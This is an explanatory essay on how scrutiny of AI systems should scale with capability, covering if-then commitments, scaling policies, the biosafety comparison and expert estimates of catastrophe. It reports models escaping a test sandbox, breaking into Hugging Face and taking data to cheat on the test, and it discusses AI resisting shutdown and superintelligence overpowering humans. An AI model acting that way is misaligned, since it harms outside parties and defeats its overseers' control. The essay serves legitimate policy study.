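# How Scrutiny of AI Systems Should Scale with Their Capability

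## What does it mean for scrutiny to rise with capability?

A program that only plays chess, a chatbot that drafts letters and an agent that writes software and operates a computer by itself are all called artificial intelligence (AI). Toh and Jain (2026) observe in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the worst harm such systems could do differs by orders of magnitude. Many researchers, companies and officials conclude that the more a system can do, the more evidence of safety its makers should produce before they develop it further or release it. People disagree about how much evidence to require, who should judge it, and whether the principle is right.

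Scrutiny takes three forms. Testing means running a system on tasks and measuring the results. Review means having people who did not build the system judge those results and the developer's reasoning about them. Restriction means limiting who may use a system, for what purposes and under what security, and at its strictest it means stopping a release or a training run.

The forms of scrutiny work together. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) called for tests by the developer's own staff (who have the deepest access), by outside researchers, and by independent auditors who would help judge whether a release was safe. The results would guide decisions about training, release and security. Toh and Jain focus on restricting access. They would let anyone download simple teaching systems, require users of research systems to register, and reserve frontier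 systems for vetted organisations.

### Frontier models, capability and propensity

Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Shevlane and colleagues add that a frontier model differs from its predecessors in scale, design or mix of abilities, so researchers understand it less well. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that *could* have abilities sufficient to threaten public safety. The word "could" matters because nobody knows what a new model can do until somebody has tested it, so a rule that covered only models proven dangerous would apply too late to require that testing.

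A system's capability is what it can do when a skilled person prompts and equips it well, while its propensity is what it tends to do without being asked. A model might be able to compose a very convincing lie and still almost never lie to its users.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. They begin with a standard model of exam performance, in which the chance of success on a task is

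$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the system's capability, $b$ is the difficulty of the task, and $a$ sets how sharply the chance of success changes around that difficulty. When capability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. With $a = 1$, a capability one unit above the difficulty gives about a 73 percent chance, and greater capability raises it further.

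A propensity can be too strong or too weak. Take a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30, and a 1 percent chance of $500. On average the gamble on $30 is worth most ($15, against $10 and $5). A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one chases the $500, so both choose badly. The formula for propensity therefore multiplies two curves, one for each way of failing:

$$P = A \, \sigma(a(\theta - b_l)) \, \sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

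Now $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, $b_l$ and $b_u$ mark the edges of the band in which the system does well, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. In experiments on six families of language models, propensities estimated from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either alone. The traits were mild, such as a preference for red over blue or a readiness to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge. The results support the distinction between capability and propensity, but they don't show how well anyone could measure a tendency to resist shutdown.

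The mathematics also suggests why most proposals grade scrutiny by capability. Capability can be ranked from lower to higher, so a developer can set a capability threshold in advance and check whether a model has reached it. Propensity is harder to measure. Shevlane and colleagues note that a model may say in conversation that it does not object to being shut down, and that this reveals little about how it would behave if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown.

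Either property can cause trouble without the other. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno contrasts a model that obediently helps a criminal with one that breaks rules while trying to help. The second model is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Musheno cites an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 as an example of the two problems converging. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and took information that helped them cheat on the test.

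### The argument and its premises

The case for graded scrutiny starts with the fact that a more capable model does well at more kinds of task, including some harmful ones. Shevlane and colleagues add that very large-scale harm is difficult to cause, and that even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail when they try. A capable assistant could make the most difference to attackers held back by a lack of skill.

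Larger possible harm justifies requiring more evidence before use. Societies already apply this reasoning elsewhere. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) points out that food and drug makers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their own products' safety.

Scrutiny costs money and delays useful products, so it should not fall equally on every system. Suppose a testing programme costs $1 million and lowers the chance of a disaster by one in ten thousand. The programme pays for itself if the disaster would cost more than $10 billion. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), an early company policy, reserved "catastrophic" for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Against a loss of $200 billion, the programme saves $20 million on average, twenty times its cost. The same testing would be wasted on a chess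 program, which could not do damage on that scale.

Danger may not follow general ability very closely. Musheno describes a point at which an actor becomes able to cause some harmful outcome. A model may bring the actor closer to that point by providing computer code or laboratory advice, but it cannot supply enriched uranium or a trusting audience. The same model therefore poses different risks when used by a novice and by a state. Narrow systems can also be dangerous despite having little or no general intelligence. Anderljung and colleagues cite a drug-discovery system that researchers directed towards toxic molecules. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. They leave such systems to separate, more targeted rules.

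People also disagree about which harm should count. Shevlane and colleagues propose treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, *assuming* misuse or misalignment. This is deliberately pessimistic, since it sets aside how likely either one is. An alternative is to count only uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. Anthropic took this approach in its 2023 policy, comparing its models with search engines and textbooks. It left rival companies' models out of the baseline so that a rival's dangerous model could not be used to justify another.

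The argument also assumes that tests can supply the evidence. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had been around for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance, so any earlier test would have understated its ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that it might not be possible to get reliable early warnings without constant false alarms.

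Restrictions work only if they stay in place. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it can no longer monitor or withdraw the copies. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a large open model for less than $200. METR warned that if only cautious companies accept the delays, reckless ones may pull ahead.

### If-then commitments

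The main way to put graded scrutiny into practice is the if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if a model can do X, we will first have safeguards Y". Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a capable model, such as refusals, monitoring and security. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, works through an example about chemical and biological weapons, and a hypothetical company can follow the same steps.

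The company, here called Northgate, has a policy with a threshold close to Karnofsky's. A model reaches it if the model's advice could give a malicious person with a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no special expertise, more than a 10 percent chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction.

Nobody can safely run that experiment, so Northgate uses substitutes. The cheapest is a written test of laboratory problem-solving. As long as its models score below people working without AI, the company can argue that they are far from the threshold. Its previous model scored 30 percent, and the people scored 45 percent. The new model scores 65 percent, so the company can no longer make that argument.

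Northgate now pays for a slower trial. Sixty volunteers attempt a harmless task that resembles the hardest part of the real one, half of them with the model's help. Nine of the thirty with the model succeed, compared with three of the thirty without it. With groups this small, the gap could be due to chance, but the policy triggers an alarm whenever the success rate doubles, well before the threshold itself is reached. Northgate wants that margin because its elicitation (the effort to draw out a model's full ability during a test) may have fallen short, and because safeguards take time to build.

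The "then" half of the promise now applies, so Northgate holds back the release. It trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a second AI system to watch for them, and moves the weights to storage that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to penetrate. An outside team tries to extract the advice and succeeds twice. Northgate closes both gaps, the team tries again and fails, and the model goes on sale. If the repairs had not worked, Northgate would have kept the model off the market and stopped training stronger ones. These steps were needed whether or not the model had a harmful propensity, because the threshold is based on what a person with bad intentions could do with it.

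Part of the appeal is political, because people can sign the promise whether they think dangerous abilities are close or remote. The first group expects it to take effect soon, and the second expects to pay for little more than the tests. But Karnofsky does not expect voluntary promises to restrain companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He also thinks such promises suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

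The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* raises a sharper objection, arguing that if somebody had written a commitment in 2020 to pause when AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour, companies would already have had to stop. Hardly anyone discussed such commitments before late 2023, so the argument is weak as a charge of broken promises. It works better as a warning that a threshold restrains nobody if whoever set it can redefine it as models approach it.

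### Origins in 2023 and the biosafety comparison

Developers tested models long before 2023, mostly for bias, truthfulness and toxic language. In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues, a group of 21 that included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed extending such testing to extreme harm. METR, then called ARC Evals, had already done some of this work, testing OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for the ability to spread copies of themselves.

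Company policies followed within months. Anthropic adopted its policy on 19 September 2023, and a week later METR published a general account of what a policy should contain: limits on capability, the protections required, evaluation procedures, a planned response when a model passes the limits, and ways for outsiders to hold the company accountable. In December, OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which graded risks from "low" to "critical" in four areas, including cybersecurity and model autonomy. OpenAI would release only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, describes tests for dangerous capabilities as central to understanding catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of mass death or of humanity losing control of its future.

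Anthropic modelled its scheme loosely on biosafety levels, the four grades of precaution for laboratories that handle infectious agents. American laboratories take these levels from CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, an advisory manual whose first edition appeared in 1984. Each level adds working practices, containment equipment and building controls to those of the level below.

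Anthropic's AI safety levels (ASL) built on one another in the same way. ASL-1, for systems such as chess programs, required nothing. ASL-2 covered the leading models of 2023. ASL-3 would begin when a model substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of autonomy, and it required security that would probably stop non-state actors from stealing the model. Anthropic left ASL-4 for later but promised to define its tests before training any ASL-3 model. In this first version, the company also committed to pausing whenever its safety measures fell behind.

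The comparison fails in several ways. Biologists can study the most dangerous pathogens, whereas Anthropic's upper levels concerned systems that nobody had built. Anthropic acknowledged this, and in a statement for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit it compared the situation to a car industry in which any new model might develop a dangerous ability.

A guide in Lab Manager explains that a biosafety level is the conclusion of a risk assessment, and that the same organism can call for different levels depending on the procedure, volume and concentration. Anthropic likewise meant its levels mainly as names for sets of safety measures, but it accepted "ASL-3 model" as shorthand. The shorthand can mislead, because the same model may need very different precautions in a chat window than with access to a power company's network.

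Another difference is that a laboratory tries to contain its organisms, while an AI company wants as many people as possible to use its model. Public health agencies wrote the biosafety levels, but Anthropic wrote its own safety levels and graded itself against them.

### The range of views

Some people see no reason for special scrutiny of capability. Yann LeCun, then AI chief at Meta, likened the debate about AI's threat to human existence to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920", as *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* recounts. Others take a milder position and would scrutinize uses of AI, such as hiring or medicine, however capable the model. Supporters of graded scrutiny include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who backed if-then commitments in the journal *Science*. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an October 2023 essay, defended the approach against calls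 for a general pause, which its author considered too vague to act on. Still others want a halt, and the strictest of them would restrict even early AI tools until people can enhance their own intelligence. Some of these positions are compatible. In October 2023, after complaints from readers, METR amended its account to clarify that it did not regard company policies as a substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses as a substitute for an immediate worldwide pause, if one were achievable.

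## How far are fears of catastrophe warranted?

The case for graded scrutiny depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is, because a small risk justifies less delay and expense than a large one. Informed people put the chance of human extinction from AI anywhere from far below 1 percent to near certainty. Some think catastrophe is the default outcome of building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Others call the risk serious but impossible to measure. Many expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did, and some critics think the arguments for catastrophe are poorly reasoned.

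### Catastrophe as the default outcome

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, make the most pessimistic case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their claim concerns superhuman AI built with anything like present methods. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human ability is not a ceiling, so companies that keep going will eventually build machines far more capable than people.
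2. Engineers grow these systems by adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs improve. They don't design the result, and they can't read its aims from the numbers.
3. Many different aims would produce the same good behaviour during training, so the aims a system ends up with will probably differ from those its makers wanted.
4. Almost any aim gives a system some use for energy, materials and freedom from interference, which brings it into conflict with people.
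5. A superintelligence would win that conflict, and its makers would get no second attempt.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes but produced a species that invented contraception. They also expect trained goals to shift once a system can rewrite itself, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

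Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, criticised the third step in an interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He objected to inferring the likelihood of a harmful design from the share of possible designs that are harmful. An airplane with 20 windows has more than a million combinations of open and closed windows, and only one has every window shut. But airplanes fly with their windows shut because the people who build them select for it. Training is also a selection process, and Garfinkel pointed out that it already produces behaviour too subtle to specify exactly, such as recognising faces.

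The reply is that builders can select only for what they can see. A plane's open window is obvious on the ground, but a misaligned aim might not affect a system's behaviour until the system had enough power to act on it. A system could also understand what people want without wanting it. Present language models follow loosely worded instructions very well, so Garfinkel was right to doubt that machines would fail to understand human preferences. That success doesn't show what a much more powerful system would do.

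The argument is a good reason to worry but a weaker reason to be nearly certain of catastrophe. If each of its five steps has a 90 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the conclusion has a 59 percent chance. At 70 percent each, the figure is 17 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that this arithmetic is misleading because many routes lead to the same disaster and safety requires blocking all of them. But that answer again depends on harmful aims being much easier to produce than harmless ones, which Garfinkel disputes.

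### A serious risk that nobody can measure

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. International Business Times reported that he added that nobody knows how to estimate the probability. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon".

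Their position rests on fewer assumptions than Yudkowsky and Soares's. AI systems are improving quickly, and competition pushes companies to release them. Researchers can't explain how the models reach their decisions, and no existing technique gives a quantitative guarantee of safety, as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found. If the possible harm is extreme and nobody can rule it out, governments should prepare before they have proof. The report's first full edition, in January 2025, called this an "evidence dilemma" because early action may prove unnecessary, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave too little time.

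Bengio chairs this series, whose latest edition is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It synthesizes existing research and does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, its writers or the governments that supported it. The interim edition called the future of general-purpose AI "remarkably uncertain", and its contributors said they still disagreed about the risks. The reports therefore support the claim that the risk deserves attention, but not any particular estimate of its size.

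*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, 2026), published in September, makes a more specific argument. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, all writing in a personal capacity. The paper starts from the fact that AI already does part of the work of building AI. In August, Anthropic put the share of this work that AI completes with only high-level supervision at 26 percent. Thousands of people do frontier AI research today. Because developers can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Those systems would help build better successors, and years of progress might take only months.

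Whether such a loop speeds up or fades depends on a quantity called the returns to research effort, $r$. The historical record in three areas of AI research suggests values of about 1.2 to 1.9, according to an account of the paper by Dong Jing, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. A simplified model shows why it matters that these exceed 1. Let $A$ be the ability of AI systems and $R$ the total research done so far, and suppose that AI does all the research, at a pace proportional to its ability:

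$$A = R^{\,r}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = A$$

Each doubling of ability then takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before. With $r = 1$, every doubling takes the same time. With $r = 0.8$, each takes 19 percent longer than the last, and with $r = 1.5$, each takes 21 percent less time. If $r = 1.5$ and the first doubling took four months, the first ten would take about seventeen and a half months in total, and the eleventh would take twelve days. Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) reports that Chan and colleagues cite modelling with a similar result. Progress might become ten times faster within a year and a half of full automation, so that a year's advance at today's pace would take about five weeks.

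Taken literally, the simplified model also predicts infinite ability after about nineteen months, so it must fail somewhere. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that such growth is impossible unless the time needed to go once around the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. But training and checking a new model takes time, however clever the researchers are. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), Chan and colleagues themselves accept that scarce computing hardware, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns to research could slow or prevent an explosion. The estimates of $r$ also come from a period when researchers and computing power grew together, and millions of extra researchers sharing the same chips might each achieve much less.

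None of this refutes the paper, because an acceleration could be dangerous long before it neared the mathematical limit. A tenfold speed-up followed by a plateau would still leave governments little time to respond. Chan and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and ask mainly for preparation. Their position is harder to refute than Yudkowsky and Soares's, but it gives less guidance, because "serious but uncertain" could describe a risk of 2 percent or 40 percent, and a government might accept a much longer delay to avoid a 40 percent risk.

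### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades and remained under human control. They reject the idea that AI is a new kind of actor that will overturn everything at once.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and the slow process by which people and institutions adapt. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had rebuilt their factories and reorganised the work, which took decades. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, that missed two thirds of cases when researchers checked it in a hospital. Failures like this make organisations cautious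 about handing over important decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor's second main claim is that people don't need to be cleverer than their machines to control them. Companies can limit a system's permissions, monitor it and build in ways to stop it. The two argue that a machine could pursue its aim at everyone's expense only if somebody gave it great power before it had proved itself in less important work. They take accidents, misuse and inequality seriously, but consider catastrophe from misalignment speculative.

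Slow adoption would offer little protection, however, if AI research were automated first. That work happens inside a few companies, with no hospital or regulator to slow it down. It is also unusually easy to automate because code runs immediately and experiments return results quickly, according to Dong Jing's account of the September paper. Scott Alexander, a writer who worked with the forecasting group AI Futures Project, raised similar objections in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) and also pointed to how quickly professionals had taken up chatbots.

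Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that using a chatbot privately is very different from reorganising a hospital around one, and that research also has bottlenecks. Observers can interpret the same facts either way. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some people see AI-assisted research as the start of a self-improving loop, while others compare it to the move from machine code to modern programming languages.

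In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for the magazine *Asterisk*. Both sides agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread soon. They also agreed that alignment remains unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems. Much of their dispute is therefore about when such AI will arrive and how much warning people will have.

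### Objections to the reasoning

Other critics argue that the case for catastrophe doesn't justify the confidence people place in it, and they make no particular forecast about how quickly AI will spread. In 2020 Garfinkel complained that the classic arguments relied on vague concepts such as "optimisation power" and on toy thought experiments. He found some newer arguments more plausible, but thought that a few blog posts were a poor basis for spending millions of dollars or redirecting many careers. He still considered AI safety one of the best fields to work in, partly because so few people were doing it.

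Yann LeCun has long argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that language models lack the understanding of the physical world that human-level intelligence requires. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, stresses how unreliable such models are. He considers extinction unlikely, but he signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause and asked the US Senate for an agency to oversee AI. Doubts about superintelligence can thus lead to very different views on regulation.

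A system can cause harm by pursuing a task too hard, even if it has no wish to dominate. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, seem to have been trying to do well on a test. Claims about what current models can't do also become outdated quickly, so they offer limited reassurance about future models.

David Thorstad, a philosopher, accepts for the sake of argument that the risk of extinction is high and asks how much it would be worth to reduce it. In the model he examines, which Riley Harris summarises for the Effective Altruism Forum, each century is worth $v$ and carries the same chance $h$ of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

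$$V = v\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}(1-h)^n = v\,\frac{1-h}{h}$$

Removing this century's risk completely raises the total to $v/h$, a gain of exactly $v$, the value of one century, however large the risk was. Cutting the risk from 20 percent to 10 percent is worth half a century, and so is cutting it from 2 percent to 1 percent. The first cut raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points and the second by only one, but humanity can expect a shorter future after surviving if the risk is higher.

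The result changes if the present is an unusually dangerous period and later centuries will be much safer. If the risk falls to 0.1 percent per century after this one, surviving this century is worth about 1,000 centuries, and the cut from 20 to 10 percent is worth about 100. Thorstad considers several arguments that the future will be this safe, including growing human wisdom and settlement of other planets, and finds none convincing. One reader objected that Thorstad left out the main reason people hold this view, the hope that a well-behaved superintelligence would protect humanity from later dangers. Another replied that one paper couldn't cover everything, and that Thorstad had at least shown how much depends on the assumption that later centuries will be safer.

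Even if Thorstad is right, scrutiny of AI may be justified. He disputes the claim that reducing extinction risk matters overwhelmingly more than anything else. A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting future generations.

Nobody has produced a more concrete argument for catastrophe, though Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, agrees that people are entitled to ask for one. When Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they explained which materials would be involved and how the reaction would work. Nielsen sees several obstacles to doing the same for superintelligence. Any plan that a person can describe in detail doesn't need superhuman intelligence to discover. A convincing argument might also lead people to prevent the disaster, and responsible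 people hesitate to publish instructions for causing one. These obstacles could explain why a detailed argument is missing even if the danger is real, but it would also be missing if there were no danger, so its absence is weak evidence for either side.

### What experts say when asked

Since the arguments don't settle the matter, people often turn to surveys. The best known comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has polled AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The project invited people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It sent 19,874 invitations and about one person in ten replied, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio.

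The main question asked for the chance that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large figures. A quarter of respondents said 1 percent or less, and a quarter said 25 percent or more, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

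Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 round. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and some started from the assumption that machines would outperform people at every task. AI Impacts tries to check for such effects by randomly assigning respondents different versions of a question. In 2023, all three versions of the extinction question produced medians of 5 or 10 percent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. This comparison tests the effect of small changes in wording, but it can't show who declined to answer because they disliked the whole subject.

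In the 2024 round, about 760 respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more. They were half of those who answered but only 4 percent of those invited. The sample could be biased in either direction. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, but the organisers think the sample has too few people from frontier companies, which publish less than they used to.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies the accuracy of predictions, held a tournament that included specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The specialists' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI this century was near 3 percent, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The superforecasters' median was about 0.4 percent.

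For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), FRI brought together 22 people, half of them worried and half sceptical, for eight weeks of reading and discussion to find out why they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group moved far towards the other. They looked for events before 2030 that might change their minds, and one of the best candidates was a finding by evaluators that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning whether evaluators had found this would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap.

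The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. Asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within a thousand years, the sceptics gave a median of 30 percent and the worried group 40 percent. Many of the sceptics thus saw a substantial chance of severe harm eventually but doubted that it could happen so soon.

FRI's current panel gives regular forecasts on more immediate questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. In late spring 2026 FRI asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population. Bloomberg,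 whose article appears in Greek as Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, drew on the panel to conclude that AI probably won't kill everyone, but that the odds are disturbingly high.

Other surveys use lower or different thresholds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgments of 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. If development continued as usual, they gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030. The survey's definition of catastrophe included more than a million deaths, but also financial losses above $100 billion, which a very bad cyberattack might cause without killing anyone. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports on a survey of 50 Nordic experts by the Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet*. Asked about extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050, three mathematics professors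 put the chance at 60 to 80 percent. Others called the evidence very weak, and some said nobody knew enough to give a figure.

### What the numbers can show

Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI cover different periods and assume different conditions, but public debate often treats them as answers to the same question. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several that made news in September. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years, but only if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

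Irving's estimate comes from a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the organisers admit that they approached people through their own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented. The interviews show that some people inside the companies are sincerely afraid, but they can't show how common the fear is.

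A more basic problem is that nobody can check the estimates against past cases. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that a figure like 10 percent gives scientific authority to a claim that no data support. An insurer's estimate of house fires rests on thousands of fires, whereas these figures are personal judgments about something that has never happened. Even expert judgment on the subject is unstable. When AI Impacts asked when machines would have a 50 percent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined answer was 2042. When it asked about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098. The organisers couldn't fully explain the 56-year gap between the answers to two such similar-sounding questions.

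Agreement can also mislead, since experts read one another's estimates. Kauk (2026) illustrates this in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, which put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a figure that matches the researchers' latest median. Kauk warns that the models were probably repeating their training data, including published polls of experts.

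A forecast may also include a guess about what governments will do. One of Hanania's readers noted that some optimists presumably expect regulation to prevent a disaster, so citing their optimism as a reason not to regulate would be a mistake. Williams stated his assumption about regulation, but most forecasters don't state theirs.

Surveys do show that serious concern extends well beyond a few activists, and that the field has no consensus that the risk is negligible. That may be enough for many decisions. Another of Hanania's readers argued that a 2 percent chance of extinction warrants very similar policies to a 17 percent chance, because both are far too high. This is persuasive for measures with few downsides, such as testing. It is less persuasive for a worldwide halt, which would also delay medicines and other benefits, so its value depends much more on the size of the risk.

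### Disagreements that matter for policy

Policymakers have to make some assumption about the speed of progress, even if they don't choose an exact probability of catastrophe. If powerful AI develops and spreads over decades, governments can learn from accidents and adjust the rules, as they did with cars. If AI research becomes automated within a few years, rules written only after accidents will come too late. Many of the 25 leading researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) expected AI to go beyond all previous technological revolutions because it could automate its own development. The most useful evidence of such an acceleration would come from inside AI companies, where it would begin.

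People also disagree about whether an AI system's ability would translate into power. Many scientific discoveries depend on observations, some of which take years, so even a large number of brilliant machines might achieve less than expected. Nielsen expects superintelligence to remove many of these bottlenecks and run into new ones. He suspects that people's intuitions about this depend on their professional training, because physicists and chemists have a sense of how much destructive potential exists in nature, while economists have a better sense of scarcity.

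A machine might not have to seize power. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks to society, says in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people are already handing decisions to AI, including decisions about whom to kill in war. This weakens the reassurance that a dangerous system would first need somebody to give it power. It also means governments can influence the outcome, for instance by keeping AI away from certain weapons and infrastructure. Nielsen adds that such limits must also cover the people who use AI, because a perfectly obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage on behalf of a dictator or a doomsday cult.

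The remaining question is whether small failures will give warning of larger ones. Garfinkel expected that they would, because if abilities grow gradually, people should see minor versions of deception or disobedience before any system is powerful enough to make them disastrous. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that a sufficiently capable system would behave well until it could no longer be stopped, so the most important failure would come without warning.

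So far, events fit Garfinkel's expectation. The attack on Hugging Face was a serious failure but not an existential catastrophe, and it brought fears about AI to many more people. In September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both said they were open to slower development, according to Insider.gr. But warnings help only if people act on them in time, and Garfinkel mentioned climate change as a danger that people saw coming and still handled badly. Gradual progress also doesn't guarantee enough time to respond. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, had long expected AI to develop relatively gradually and safely, but in September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

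### The scrutiny each position recommends

Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international ban on building superintelligence, because they see little value in testing a system that could kill its testers. An international authority would monitor computing power and might limit anyone outside its supervision to as few as eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to enforce such limits by bombing data centres. He also favours making people more intelligent before anyone tries again to build a superintelligence.

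People who think the risk is serious but uncertain want closer review now and the power to impose restrictions quickly. Chan and colleagues propose placing independent auditors inside frontier companies, much as American nuclear inspectors work permanently at power plants. Companies would have to report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast its abilities are growing and whether it takes part in important research decisions. Chan and colleagues also suggest safety requirements for continued development, a limit on how fast capabilities can grow and the option of shutting down dangerous experiments. Governments would prepare emergency plans for cyberattacks, pandemics and loss of control.

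Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on how people use AI and on making society more resilient. They would put many defences outside the model, for example in email systems and computer security, because a model often has no information about whether somebody will use an email for marketing or fraud. They favour transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few approved companies because they think this would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

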